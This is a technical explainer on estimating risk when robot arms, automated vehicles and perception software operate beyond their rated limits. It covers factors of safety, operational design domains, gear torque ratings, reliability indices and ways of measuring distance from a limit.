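# Modelling risk when a robot operates outside its rated limits

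## What it means for a robot to leave its rated envelope

A robot's rated envelope is the range of loads, speeds and surroundings in which its manufacturer expects it to perform as specified. Engineers usually build the machine somewhat stronger than the rating requires, so a robot that goes slightly past its limits tends to keep working. Further out, the chance of a broken joint or a collision rises, often at an unknown rate because nobody has tested the robot there. Risk modelling outside the rated limits means estimating that chance and using the estimate to help decide whether the robot should stop or carry on.

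A robot arm's condition at any moment is a list of values such as load, speed, reach and air temperature. The operating envelope (OE) is the set of all conditions the arm could be in, with one dimension for each value. The normal operating set (N) is the part of OE in which the maker rates the arm to perform as specified. If the maker rates an arm for 10 kg at 1 m/s and a worker uses it to lift 12 kg, the arm has left N but is still in OE. The arm cannot leave OE, so "leaving the rated envelope" always means leaving N.

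How much this matters depends on the margin. Suppose the engineers calculated that the weakest joint fails at 15 kg. The factor of safety is the load at which something fails divided by its rated load, here 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. Adding the margin to N gives a larger set, FOS, whose edge is the factor-of-safety boundary. The 12 kg lift is outside N but inside FOS. The arm may sag or miss its target by more than the datasheet allows, but its designers left room for the load. An 18 kg lift is outside both sets. Exceedance is how far a condition lies past a limit, as a fraction of that limit. The 12 kg lift exceeds the rated limit by 20%, and the 18 kg lift exceeds the factor-of-safety boundary by 20%, so an exceedance figure means little unless the limit is stated.

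At 18 kg the joint might still hold, because the 15 kg figure was calculated for a typical joint, and real joints vary in material and wear. The worker faces a risk, which is a probability of harm over a stated time or number of uses (such as one dropped load in 50 lifts), weighted by severity where severity varies. The risk surface is the actual risk at each condition outside the factor-of-safety boundary, whether or not anyone has modelled it. A risk model is a function that estimates the risk surface from tests, physics or data, and its estimates can be wrong.

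These numbers are close to those of a real machine. Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, originally designed its UR10e arm to lift 10 kg. New units lift 12.5 kg, which Universal Robots' *Frequently asked questions* attributes to hardware and software improvements. A 12 kg lift is therefore outside N for an early UR10e and inside N for a later one. The limit is also easy to exceed unknowingly, because payload includes the gripper. When it announced the increase, Universal Robots gave the example of a 10 kg carton held by a 2.5 kg gripper. The carton alone would be within an early unit's limit, but the carton and gripper together would be 25% over it.

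The load limit also depends on speed and acceleration. ISO (2013), the international standards body, defines a robot's load as the force or torque it can exert "under specified conditions of velocity and acceleration". Holding 12 kg stationary takes an upward force of about 118 newtons, and so does accelerating 10 kg upwards at 2 m/s². A worker who respects the 10 kg limit but jerks the arm about can therefore strain the joints as much as one who ignores the limit and moves gently. This means N need not be a rectangle when plotted against load and speed.

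### The framework and its purpose

Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) set out the nested sets and the risk surface in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, a short paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's tank research centre. They write N ⊆ FOS ⊆ OE, meaning that every normal condition lies within the margin set, and the margin set lies within the envelope. The robot's state, φ, is a single point in OE, and they ask when it counts as anomalous. A state in N is not anomalous, while a state far outside FOS is. The cases in between are uncertain. A state slightly past FOS may not be anomalous, but the probability that it is grows with its distance past FOS.

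The paper's example is a car with its engine at the redline, the top of its permitted range of revolutions. Briefly reaching the redline while overtaking is unremarkable, but holding the engine there for minutes is not, although the state φ is the same in both cases. The paper therefore proposes that a monitor track how long and how often the robot stays in a risky state, as well as its position in the envelope.

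The researchers wanted all this for anomaly detection, which uses software to watch a robot's data for signs that something is wrong. It works best when the cause is a fault. In the case of the worker with the 12 kg load, the robot's behaviour is unusual, but no part has failed and somebody intends it. An operator may even push a robot to its limits in what Gupta and colleagues call "a completely rational act of desperation". Stopping the robot for every anomaly would be a poor response because, as they point out, robots often behave anomalously without failing, and frequent false alarms wear down operators' trust. An estimate of risk is a better basis for an emergency stop because it separates harmless anomalies from those that are about to hurt someone.

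The paper acknowledges that the surface is mostly unknown, because OE usually has many dimensions and nobody has tested most of the combinations. It also treats as necessarily true, without offering data, that the surface steepens with distance from FOS. It expects engineers to define the risk model by rigorous testing where OE is small, but expects that the risk model will have to be learned where OE is large, as in autonomous driving. The paper distinguishes small from large by the "cardinality" of OE, meaning the number of conditions in it. Taken strictly, this cannot be right, since load alone can take infinitely many values and engineers can still test it well by sampling a few dozen weights. It is more useful to read "cardinality" as the number of attributes and how strongly they interact.

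The paper's formula for the region outside the margin, FOS \ OE, needs correcting before reuse. It means everything in FOS that is not in OE. Since FOS lies inside OE, that set is empty, and a monitor programmed with the formula as printed would never raise an alarm. The intended set is clearly OE \ FOS, everything in the envelope that lies outside the margin.

Gupta and colleagues tested a monitor for detecting anomalies in a robot's behaviour, but did not go on to build a risk model. They used a Turtlebot 2, a low-cost open-source robot, running ROS 2, the software through which a robot's components pass messages to each other. They ran the robot along set paths and injected random combinations of jerky changes of direction, controller disconnects, counter-intuitive routes and varying speeds. The monitor used the timing of the messages, recorded to the millisecond, because a surprising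 rate or sequence might indicate an anomaly. It detected the anomalies 70% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret because the paper reports neither the number of runs nor the rate of false alarms, and a monitor that went off at random in 70% of all runs would score just as well. More importantly, message timing carries no direct information about load, slope or distance from a limit. The trial provides evidence on whether a simple program can notice odd traffic between components, but not on whether anyone can estimate a risk surface or use one to stop a robot sensibly. The recorder that subscribed to every message also made the system hang and lose messages, which hindered real-time monitoring.

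### Three ways out

The worker left N deliberately by choosing a load that moved φ across a boundary that did not itself move. This kind of exit is the easiest to catch, at least in principle, because the robot receives the command before acting on it and can weigh the load before swinging it.

A robot can also leave N because its surroundings change while its instructions do not. Gupta and colleagues describe a robot meant only for flat floors that finds itself on a slope. In their terms, a function F defines normal behaviour and is valid under a set of assumptions A, which here includes the flat floor. The monitoring systems they knew of compared the robot's behaviour with F but did not check A, which would have meant measuring the floor. A slope may eventually cause a departure from F, perhaps by making the wheels slip, but by then the robot is already on it.

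A robot can also leave its envelope through degradation, where φ stays the same and the boundary moves. Suppose gearbox wear has cut the load an arm can safely carry from 10 kg to 7 kg. An 8 kg job that used to be inside N is now outside it, though the load, speed and floor are unchanged. A monitor that compares the load with the datasheet will not detect the problem, because the datasheet describes a new arm. Gupta and colleagues mention broken parts as a cause of failure, but in their notation N and FOS are fixed sets. Representing a worn robot would require letting both sets vary with time, as N(t) and FOS(t), and estimating them from the robot's own condition.

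In practice, the three ways of leaving the envelope combine. A worn arm on a sloping floor, with a hurried operator, may be well outside its limits even though no single change would have taken it there. The three are still worth distinguishing because each requires different measurements, and a robot equipped to detect one may miss the others.

### The operational design domain

In automated driving, the counterpart of the rated envelope is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The usual definition comes from SAE International, an engineering society. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats it and notes that these conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and road features. Aviation has a similar, older concept, the flight envelope. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization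 for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains that a flight envelope specifies at least the combinations of altitude and Mach number in which an aircraft type must operate properly. Despite its name, a flight envelope therefore corresponds to N rather than OE, as does an ODD.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the idea a mathematical form close to that of Gupta and colleagues. He starts from a list of attributes and calls the set of all combinations of their values the operational domain. The ODD is a subset of this domain, which engineers define with a list of statements that must all be true. His example has three statements: the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. A car doing 50 km/h on a motorway with no pedestrians is inside the ODD. If someone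 then walks along the carriageway, the second statement is false and the car is outside the ODD, even though its speed and the road have not changed.

Shakeri's scheme for cars differs from Gupta and colleagues' scheme for the arm in two ways. First, it has two sets instead of three, with no equivalent of FOS. A car is either inside its ODD or outside it, and the engineers state no margin beyond the edge. Second, under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an attribute missing from the ODD specification can take any value. If the engineers never mentioned smoke, a road covered in thick smoke is formally within the ODD, however badly the cameras work in it.

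A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for specifying ODDs, distinguishes the ODD from two other domains. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in which people expect the vehicle to operate once deployed. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. Suppose a shuttle built only for light rain, less than 2.5 mm an hour, serves a city that gets cloudbursts. Its target domain is wider than its ODD from the first day of service, and during a cloudburst its current domain is outside the ODD. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it asks for fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

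Driving limits depend on each other, as load and speed do for the arm. ISO gives the example of a system with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A car travelling at 60 km/h when rain starts leaves its ODD without changing speed, and has to slow to 40 km/h to return to it.

All three exits occur on the road, though writers on driving classify them differently. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a joint publication of ISO and SAE, gives two grounds for abandoning normal driving, which are a failure in the vehicle or its driving system and an exit from the ODD. Either can lead the vehicle to seek a minimal risk condition, defined as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. In one example, a radar sensor fails, and the system slows down and keeps driving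 for several seconds while a person prepares to take over. Under this scheme, degradation does not change the ODD. Shakeri mentions another option, where engineers define smaller ODD regions for a vehicle with impaired functions. Losing a radar would then shrink the ODD, and fog that the car could have handled that morning might now lie outside it.

The boundary also depends on who defines it. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists flash ice, flooding and local fog banks as driving failures within the ODD, alongside hardware faults and violent interventions by occupants, and has a separate list for exceeding the ODD's limits. A developer whose ODD excludes icy roads would count flash ice as an exit. The danger to the passengers is the same either way, so a count of ODD exits is little use for judging risk unless one knows how the developer defined the ODD.

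Early ODDs mainly described where a company could deploy a vehicle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) traces how researchers have since turned them into something the vehicle checks as it drives. The check has several steps, any of which can fail. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes these steps for automated trucks running between freight hubs. The truck has to classify the conditions correctly, recognise that they fall outside the permitted ones, and carry out the manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. If recognition fails, the truck may drive on, perhaps competently. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle in this position, which can still drive but may no longer be able to stop safely. Near the edge of its ODD, it could cross back and forth many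 times without detecting any of the crossings. If a component fails during one of them, whether the vehicle can still reach a safe stop may depend on luck.

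## Setting the rated limits and the factor-of-safety boundary

Engineers who rate a robot arm start from the loads at which its parts fail. Gear teeth may skip or crack, a bolted joint may slip, a motor may overheat, or a gripper may drop the carton. To compare these limits, the engineers convert them all to one quantity, here the payload. If the shoulder gear fails at 15 kg, a wrist bearing at 22 kg and the base bolts at 30 kg, the gear limits the whole arm, and thicker bolts would not raise that limit. The engineers choose a factor of safety, say 1.5, divide 15 kg by it, and publish a rating of 10 kg.

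Alongside the factor of safety (failing load ÷ allowed load), engineers calculate a margin of safety:

margin of safety = failing load ÷ (required factor × allowed load) − 1

The margin of safety shows how much strength a part has left after meeting the required factor. For the shoulder gear it is 15 ÷ (1.5 × 10) − 1 = 0, so the gear just meets the requirement. For the wrist bearing it is 0.47. A negative margin means the engineers must strengthen the part or lower the rating. Some engineers leave out the required factor and define the margin as the part's actual factor of safety minus one, which would give the gear 0.5. A quoted margin is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

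### The aircraft rule

Aviation has the best-known rule of this kind. US regulations define limit loads as "the maximum loads to be expected in service" (the wording in the helicopter rules in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of federal regulations). Ultimate loads are limit loads multiplied by a factor of safety. Section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets that factor at 1.5 for large transport aeroplanes unless another rule sets a different one, and the current eCFR rules for smaller aeroplanes use the same figure. If engineers expect a wing to carry at most 100 tonnes in service, it has to withstand 150.

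At limit load the structure may flex, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008) rules out "detrimental, permanent deformation" in small aeroplanes. At ultimate load it may deform permanently but must hold for at least three seconds without breaking. SKYbrary's aviation safety page *Ultimate Load* takes this condition from the European rules and notes that the three-second requirement does not apply to dynamic tests that simulate real loading. Limit load therefore corresponds to the edge of N, and ultimate load to the factor-of-safety boundary.

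A safety factor of 1.5 means different things for an aircraft and a robot arm. An aircraft may meet its limit load once in its life, in a violent gust, while an arm rated for 10 kg may lift 10 kg every few seconds for years. The aircraft's builders also have to show that the structure reaches its ultimate load of 150 tonnes, so that figure is a minimum, whereas the arm's 15 kg is only a typical value.

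Even aviation sometimes requires a margin larger than 1.5. A pressurised cabin in a smaller aeroplane must be designed for 1.33 times the pressure at which its relief valve opens, with all other loads left out. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives a required strength of about twice the relief pressure. Engineers generally choose a larger factor where strength varies a lot, where they know little about the loads, or where a failure would kill someone. They choose a smaller one where keeping weight down matters and they can test thoroughly.

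### Two load limits in the robot vocabulary

ISO 8373, the international vocabulary standard for robotics, also defines two maximum loads. The *rated load* is the most the robot can take in normal operating conditions "without degradation of any performance specification". The *limiting load* is the most the manufacturer states it can take "without any damage or failure to the robot mechanism under restricted operating conditions". Both quotations come from ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the draft of the next edition.

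The distinction already appears in the 1994 edition, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Manipulating Industrial Robots* (1999). The current edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2021), keeps it. It also appears in the draft Chinese national standard (GB/T) *机器人技术 词汇* (2024), an identical adoption of the 2021 edition in translation. The main change since 1994 is that both limits now cover loads on a mobile platform as well as loads at the end of an arm.

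Suppose the maker of the 10 kg arm states a limiting load of 13 kg at half speed. The arm should be able to carry 12 kg at up to half speed without breaking, but neither the rated load nor the limiting load gives any assurance that it can do so at full speed. The arm's factor of safety is not 13 ÷ 10 = 1.3, because 13 kg is not a failing load and the two figures apply at different speeds. The rated load lies on the edge of N. The limiting load lies somewhere inside FOS, and only the maker, if anyone, knows how far it is from the factor-of-safety boundary.

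The definition of limiting load does not mention duration, whereas ISO's separate term *maximum force* means a force, excluding inertial effects, that can act continuously without permanent damage. ISO 8373 is only a vocabulary, so it does not require manufacturers to publish a limiting load. A buyer who has only the rated load knows where N ends but not how far FOS extends.

ISO's safety standard for industrial robots, *Robotics: Safety requirements*, covers intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A hurried worker lifting 12 kg with an arm rated for 10 kg could well count as foreseeable misuse. The standard excludes hazards from severe conditions beyond the manufacturer's specifications, such as extreme climates or use in a freezer.

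### One gear with four torque figures

The payload rating of an arm does not show several time-dependent limits that are easier to see in a single joint. Many robot joints contain a strain-wave gear, in which an elliptical plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid outer ring. In a gear with a ratio of 100, the motor turns the plug 100 times for each turn of the joint. Harmonic Drive's *CSG-2A Component Sets Engineering Data* (2014) gives four torques for one such gear, the CSG-25 at ratio 100.

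| Figure | Torque | What it permits | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated torque | 87 Nm | Nothing directly: it is a reference point for calculating life | Median life of 50,000 hours at rated speed |
| Average torque | 140 Nm | The weighted average over a whole working cycle | Indefinitely, though median life falls to about 12,000 hours at rated speed |
| Repeatable peak torque | 204 Nm | Starting and braking in normal work | Part of every cycle, if the average stays within 140 Nm |
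| Momentary peak torque | 369 Nm | Emergency stops and collisions | A limited number of brief events, never in the normal cycle |

The name "rated torque" is misleading here, because Harmonic Drive states that it does not use this figure to choose the size of a gear. A gear rated at 87 Nm can average 140 Nm, 61% above its rated torque, and still be within its limits, so measuring exceedance from 87 Nm would trigger alarms during normal work. The higher load does shorten the gear's life. The maker's formula for median life divides by the cube of the average torque, so, other things being equal, the median life at 140 Nm is about 24% of that at 87 Nm.

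The average is not an ordinary one either. Harmonic Drive weights each phase of the cycle by its speed and duration, and cubes the torque:

T_av = ∛(Σ|nᵢ|Tᵢ³tᵢ ÷ Σ|nᵢ|tᵢ)

Here T is the torque in each phase, n the speed and t the duration. Take a joint that turns at constant speed and alternates between 200 Nm and 50 Nm. If it spends 30% of its time at 200 Nm, the weighted average is about 135 Nm, which is acceptable. At 40% the average is about 149 Nm, which is not acceptable, even though the torque never exceeds the 204 Nm peak. The ordinary average at 40% is 110 Nm, so using it would have led to the cycle being wrongly accepted.

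For emergency stops, the maker limits the number of events:

N = 10,000 ÷ (2 × n/60 × i × t)

In this formula n is the joint's speed in revolutions per minute, i is the gear ratio and t is the length of the stop in seconds. The divisor is the number of times the cup flexes during one stop, at two flexes per turn of the elliptical plug. A stop that lasts 0.15 seconds at 14 revolutions per minute flexes the cup seven times, so the gear can take 1,428 such stops. That is almost four years of one emergency stop a day, or just under a year of four a day. If each stop lasts 0.3 seconds, the gear can take half as many.

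A torque of 300 Nm is therefore within the gear's limits during a rare emergency stop but not if it recurs in every cycle. The gear maker's limits give numerical values for Gupta and colleagues' redline example. A torque sensor alone could not apply them, because its reading does not show whether an emergency stop is the 10th or the 2,000th. The formula is crude in that it leaves out the size of the peak, so a stop at 210 Nm uses as much of the allowance as a stop at 369 Nm.

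The 369 Nm figure is a limit on use, and the gear presumably breaks at some higher torque, so 369 divided by 204, or 1.8, is not the gear's factor of safety. In this size of gear, the bolts that hold the outer ring can transmit 419 Nm and those that hold the cup 529 Nm. The weaker set can therefore transmit only about 3% more than 408 Nm, the largest momentary peak the maker permits in a collision for any ratio in this size. Someone who fitted a stronger gear to get past the 369 Nm limit would soon be limited by the bolts.

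### The same factor, different chances of failure

A factor of safety is the ratio of one strength value to one load value, but strength varies between arms and load varies between lifts. Two arms with the same factor can therefore have very different chances of failing.

Let R be an arm's strength and S the load on it. The arm fails if R is less than S. Suppose that R and S are independent and that both follow normal distributions, with means μR and μS and standard deviations σR and σS. The difference R − S is then also normal, and the reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between its mean and zero:

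β = (μR − μS) ÷ √(σR² + σS²)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger β means a safer arm.

If the mean strength is 150 and the mean load is 100, in any unit, the factor of safety is 1.5. With standard deviations of 15 for strength and 10 for load, β is 50 ÷ 18.0 = 2.77, and about 0.3% of lifts by randomly chosen arms end in failure. Doubling the standard deviations to 30 and 20 lowers β to 1.39 and raises the failure rate to about 8%, roughly 30 times as high, although the factor of safety is still 1.5. To get back to 0.3% with standard deviations that stay at 20% of the means, the engineers would need a factor of about 2.5.

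They could also reduce the variation. If every load were exactly 100, failures in the first case would fall from 0.3% to about 0.04%. This is a reason for the robot to weigh each load before swinging it, and for the factory to test each arm before shipping and reject the weak ones.

These percentages are for one lift, and a probability of failure means little without the number of uses it covers. The risk over a working life is higher, but multiplying the single-lift risk by the number of lifts gives the wrong answer, because the load changes with every lift while the arm's strength stays roughly the same. The risk over 1,000 lifts depends on the heaviest load among them. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, that load is typically about 132. Putting it into the formula gives a probability of failure of roughly 13% for an arm whose risk on a single lift was 0.3%, even if the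 arm does not wear.

The calculation also affects how to read the factor-of-safety (FOS) boundary. For the 10 kg arm, the boundary is at 15 kg because a typical joint fails there. About half of all joints are weaker than that, so the chance of failure at the boundary is already about 50%. If the joints' strength has a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, the worker's 12 kg lift, well inside the boundary, would break about 2% of them. An aircraft-style boundary, set at a load the structure must withstand, would carry much less risk. Gupta and colleagues draw their risk surface only outside the FOS boundary, which makes sense if engineers set the boundary where failures are still rare, but much less sense if they set it at the average strength.

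The formula is least reliable for small probabilities such as 0.3%, which come from the tail of the distribution. Engineers who break 20 joints can estimate the mean and standard deviation fairly well, but they learn almost nothing about the weakest joint in 300. If a bad batch of castings gives the real distribution a longer tail than the normal curve, the true probability could be several times higher than the formula gives for the same β. β is therefore safer for comparing designs than for predicting how many will fail.

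### Limits that depend on each other

A datasheet usually lists maximum payload, reach and speed on separate lines, which makes N look like a box. In a real arm the limits interact. The torque on a shoulder joint that holds a load straight out is

T = m × r × (g + a)

where m is the mass, r the reach, g gravity (9.81 m/s²) and a the upward acceleration. Suppose the joint contains the CSG-25, with its repeatable peak of 204 Nm, and ignore the weight of the arm itself. Each of these lifts is then within the torque limit:

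- 16 kg at 1 m, accelerating at 2 m/s² (189 Nm)
- 10 kg at 1.5 m, accelerating at 2 m/s² (177 Nm)
- 10 kg at 1 m, accelerating at 10 m/s² (198 Nm)

Taking the largest value from each column would give limits of 16 kg, 1.5 m and 10 m/s². A lift at all three maxima would put 475 Nm on the gear, more than twice the repeatable peak and well above even the 369 Nm limit for collisions. Even with gentle acceleration, lifting the full load at full reach would put 283 Nm on the gear, which is still too much for normal work. A monitor that checked each value only against its own maximum would allow both lifts.

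The engineer could instead publish a smaller box that fits inside the true limits, such as 10 kg, 1 m and 10 m/s². That is safe, but it rules out the 16 kg lift and the 1.5 m reach, both of which the gear can handle. Crane makers deal with this by publishing charts of the permitted load at each radius. A robot can do better, since its controller has the reach and acceleration and can calculate the torque before the robot moves.

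Strength is not the only limit that changes with reach. A load on the end of a springy gear tends to vibrate, and Harmonic Drive recommends a resonance frequency of at least 8 Hz for the base joint of a typical jointed arm. The frequency is

f = (1/2π) × √(K/J)

where K is the gear's stiffness, 31,000 Nm per radian for the CSG-25 at low torque, and J is the load's moment of inertia, roughly m × r². Because reach enters as a square, this limit tightens faster than the torque limit. At 1 m, vibration limits the load to about 12 kg, while the gear has the torque for about 17 kg at 2 m/s². At 1.5 m the figures are about 5.5 kg and 11.5 kg. Closer in than about 0.7 m, the order reverses and torque becomes the tighter limit.

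N and FOS can have different shapes. In this joint, vibration limits good performance over most of the reach, and the strength limit is higher. The ratio of FOS to N is 1.4 at a reach of 1 m and 2.1 at 1.5 m. A single factor of safety for the whole arm would therefore be wrong for at least one of those reaches, and a robot 20% over its rated payload could be in more danger with its arm half folded than at full stretch.

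### Perception software

The cameras and software that a robot uses to recognise objects can fail in fog or glare, but they have no breaking load to measure. This may be why Shakeri's scheme for cars has an ODD but no equivalent of FOS.

The simplest way to apply a factor of safety to software is to divide the performance it achieves by the performance it needs. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 m to stop. If its software detects pedestrians at 46 m in clear weather, it has a factor of safety of 2. Fog thick enough to cut the detection distance to 23 m is equivalent to the load at which a structure fails. The engineers could set the edge of the ODD at the fog density where the detection distance falls to, for example, 35 m, which leaves a factor of about 1.5.

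A factor of safety works only if a robot that passes a harder test will also pass the easier ones. An arm that holds 15 kg will also hold 10 kg under the same conditions, so one test at 15 kg covers every lighter load. This isn't guaranteed for perception software, which may detect a pedestrian in thick fog and miss another in light drizzle because of an unusual coat or a reflection on the road. A detection distance is an average over many pedestrians, and the software may miss some of them for reasons that have little to do with the fog.

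*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) takes a more formal approach, adapting four engineering strategies to machine learning as training objectives that go beyond average accuracy. One of the four is safety reserves, the family that includes factors of safety. One could quantify such a reserve by dividing the error rate that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate by the error rate in tests. If the car can tolerate one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters and the software misses one in 20,000, the factor is 2. But this factor applies to a probability, and it holds only where the road resembles the tests. Engineers can learn very little from it past the edge of the ODD, where a reserve would be most useful.

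*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) develops a method that comes closer to a literal breaking load. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough majority, a theorem guarantees, to a chosen level of statistical confidence, that no change to the original image smaller than a certain radius can alter the result. Dividing the radius by the largest disturbance expected in service would give a factor of safety. Like the aircraft's ultimate load, the radius is a demonstrated strength, and the true failure point may lie beyond it.

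The radius measures changes in pixel values, and the guarantee covers only tiny changes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues raised that to 71% in 2022. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 pixel values, so brightening all of them by a third of one grey level out of 255 is enough to reach the 0.5 radius. A passing cloud changes an image by far more than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although the software may well still give the correct answer.

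## Measuring how far outside its limits a robot is

A delivery robot might carry 2 kg too much up a slope 3 degrees too steep, in rain 1 mm an hour too heavy. Engineers can't add these overshoots directly because their units differ, so they first convert each one to an exceedance, (actual value − limit) ÷ limit. A speed of 1.2 m/s on an arm rated for 1 m/s and a 12 kg lift on an arm rated for 10 kg are both 20% over. For a lower limit, the formula is (limit − actual value) ÷ limit, so a car that needs 100 m of visibility and has 80 m is also 20% outside its limit.

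Expressing an exceedance as a fraction of the limit makes sense only when zero on the scale means none of the quantity. If an arm has a temperature limit of 40°C and the workshop reaches 44°C, the exceedance is 10% in Celsius, 7% in Fahrenheit and 1.3% in kelvin, although the temperatures are the same in all three. The fraction is also undefined when the limit is zero, as it is for the slope limit of a robot built only for flat floors.

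Dividing the excess by the gap between the rated limit and the point of failure avoids both problems. If the arm is rated to 40°C and fails at 60°C, then at 44°C it has used 20% of its margin on any temperature scale. If the robot rated for flat floors tips over at 10 degrees, a slope of 3 degrees uses 30%. This method only works if someone knows where the robot fails.

### Combining several limits

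The simplest way to combine exceedances is to take the largest. This misleads when a robot is over several limits at once, because 20% over one limit gives the same score as 20% over five. The Euclidean sum counts all of them by squaring each exceedance, adding the squares and taking the square root:

E = √(e₁² + e₂² + …)

With the Euclidean sum, a robot that is 20% over each of five limits scores 45%. But the score depends on how the engineers listed the limits. If they include the load twice, once in kilograms and once as the force on the wrist, a 20% overload scores 28% instead of 20%.

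Both methods also assume that 10% over one limit is as bad as 10% over any other. Consider an arm rated for 10 kg and 1 m/s. In state A it carries 12 kg at 0.5 m/s, and in state B it carries 10.5 kg at 1.05 m/s. A has the larger exceedance, 20% against 5%, and also the larger Euclidean sum. But if the load hits someone, the injury depends partly on its kinetic energy, ½mv², which is 1.5 J in A and 5.8 J in B. Only B exceeds the 5 J of a full load at full speed, the most the ratings allow.

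Either ranking can be right, because A is worse for the shoulder joint, which has to hold 12 kg against gravity, while B is worse for a bystander. We can therefore use distance as a proxy for danger only after specifying which harm we mean. Gupta and colleagues link the steepness of the risk surface to distance from the factor-of-safety boundary, but they leave that distance "abstract, non-continuous", so nobody can test their claim until someone chooses how to measure the distance.

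Signed distance is the distance from the robot's state to the nearest point on the boundary of its rated limits, counted as negative inside the boundary and positive outside. It works for a region of any shape, not just a box, and also shows how close a robot inside its limits is to leaving them. The axes still need a common scale because they can have different units.

Signed distance is misleading when the robot cannot reach the nearest boundary point. In ISO's example, a car has a lower speed limit in rain. If the car is doing 60 km/h in a drizzle of 0.1 mm an hour, the nearest permitted condition is the same speed on a dry road, a tiny distance away. But the car cannot stop the drizzle, so it has to slow to the rain limit of 40 km/h. Measuring only along the dimensions that the robot controls is more useful.

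Mahalanobis distance starts from past data instead of stated limits. It measures how far a condition lies from the average, in standard deviations, and allows for attributes that tend to rise and fall together:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the current condition, μ is the mean of the recorded ones and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each attribute and the correlations between them. With two attributes this reduces to

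D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the mean in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation.

Suppose a log of the arm's past lifts has a mean load of 6 kg with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and a mean speed of 0.6 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. Workers move heavy loads slowly, so the correlation is −0.8. The results for A, B and an empty arm standing still are:

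| Measure | State A | State B | Empty and still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest exceedance | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Euclidean sum | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.4 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Kinetic energy of the load | 1.5 J | 5.8 J | 0 J |

Mahalanobis distance puts B further out than A because heavy loads rarely move fast in this log. It puts the empty arm furthest out, although that condition is harmless, because the log contains no lift that was both very light and very slow. The distance measures how unusual a condition is, not how dangerous it is. If workers overload the arm every day, the overloads enter the log and their distance shrinks.

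A single mean also summarizes a robot with two jobs poorly. For example, an arm that lifts either 2 kg quickly or 9 kg slowly never carries its mean load.

### An envelope built from data

One way around this is to measure distance from every recorded condition instead of from their average. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) do this in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* to build an operational design domain (ODD) directly from records. Their method is meant for systems whose conditions are too complicated for experts to write down in advance.

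Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes an anchor. Around it the researchers place a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The exponent contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, now measured from one anchor. In practice Σᵢ has only diagonal entries, so each kernel has its own width along each attribute but ignores local correlations. The method then combines the kernels into one score, the affinity:

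α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

If three nearby anchors contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73. Several weak anchors can together produce a high affinity. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by conformal calibration, which limits how often the system wrongly excludes valid conditions.

Engineers may also have records of conditions that they know are outside the robot's limits. The affinity at each of these points must be below a ceiling set lower than the threshold. The program finds the outside point with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it by a fixed factor, and repeats until every outside point is below the ceiling. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends, but it does not guarantee low affinity for dangerous conditions that nobody recorded.

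Units also matter when choosing kernel widths, because a width of 1 means something different in grams and in kilograms. The researchers therefore rescale each attribute and set the widths from the typical gap between neighbouring anchors. With 1,000 anchors, the widest kernels span about 2.6 such gaps, and isolated anchors get narrower ones. In a two-dimensional test, regions built with fixed widths had a 19–29% overlap with the true region, compared with 86–90% for widths set from the data. Overlap here is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. Fixed widths also did worse with more data, because the tails of the kernels added up and pushed the boundary outwards.

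Christensen and colleagues compared their kernel method with a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the anchors. A convex hull fills in dents, holes and gaps, so it can classify a robot as safe in conditions the robot has never met. On a region made of two separate discs, the overlap was 86% for the kernels and 49% for the hull. On a banana-shaped region, the figures were 78% and 34%. On a ring, the hull did slightly better, at 90% against 89%, but its errors were more serious because many lay deep in the hole, while the kernels' errors lay in a thin band along the edge.

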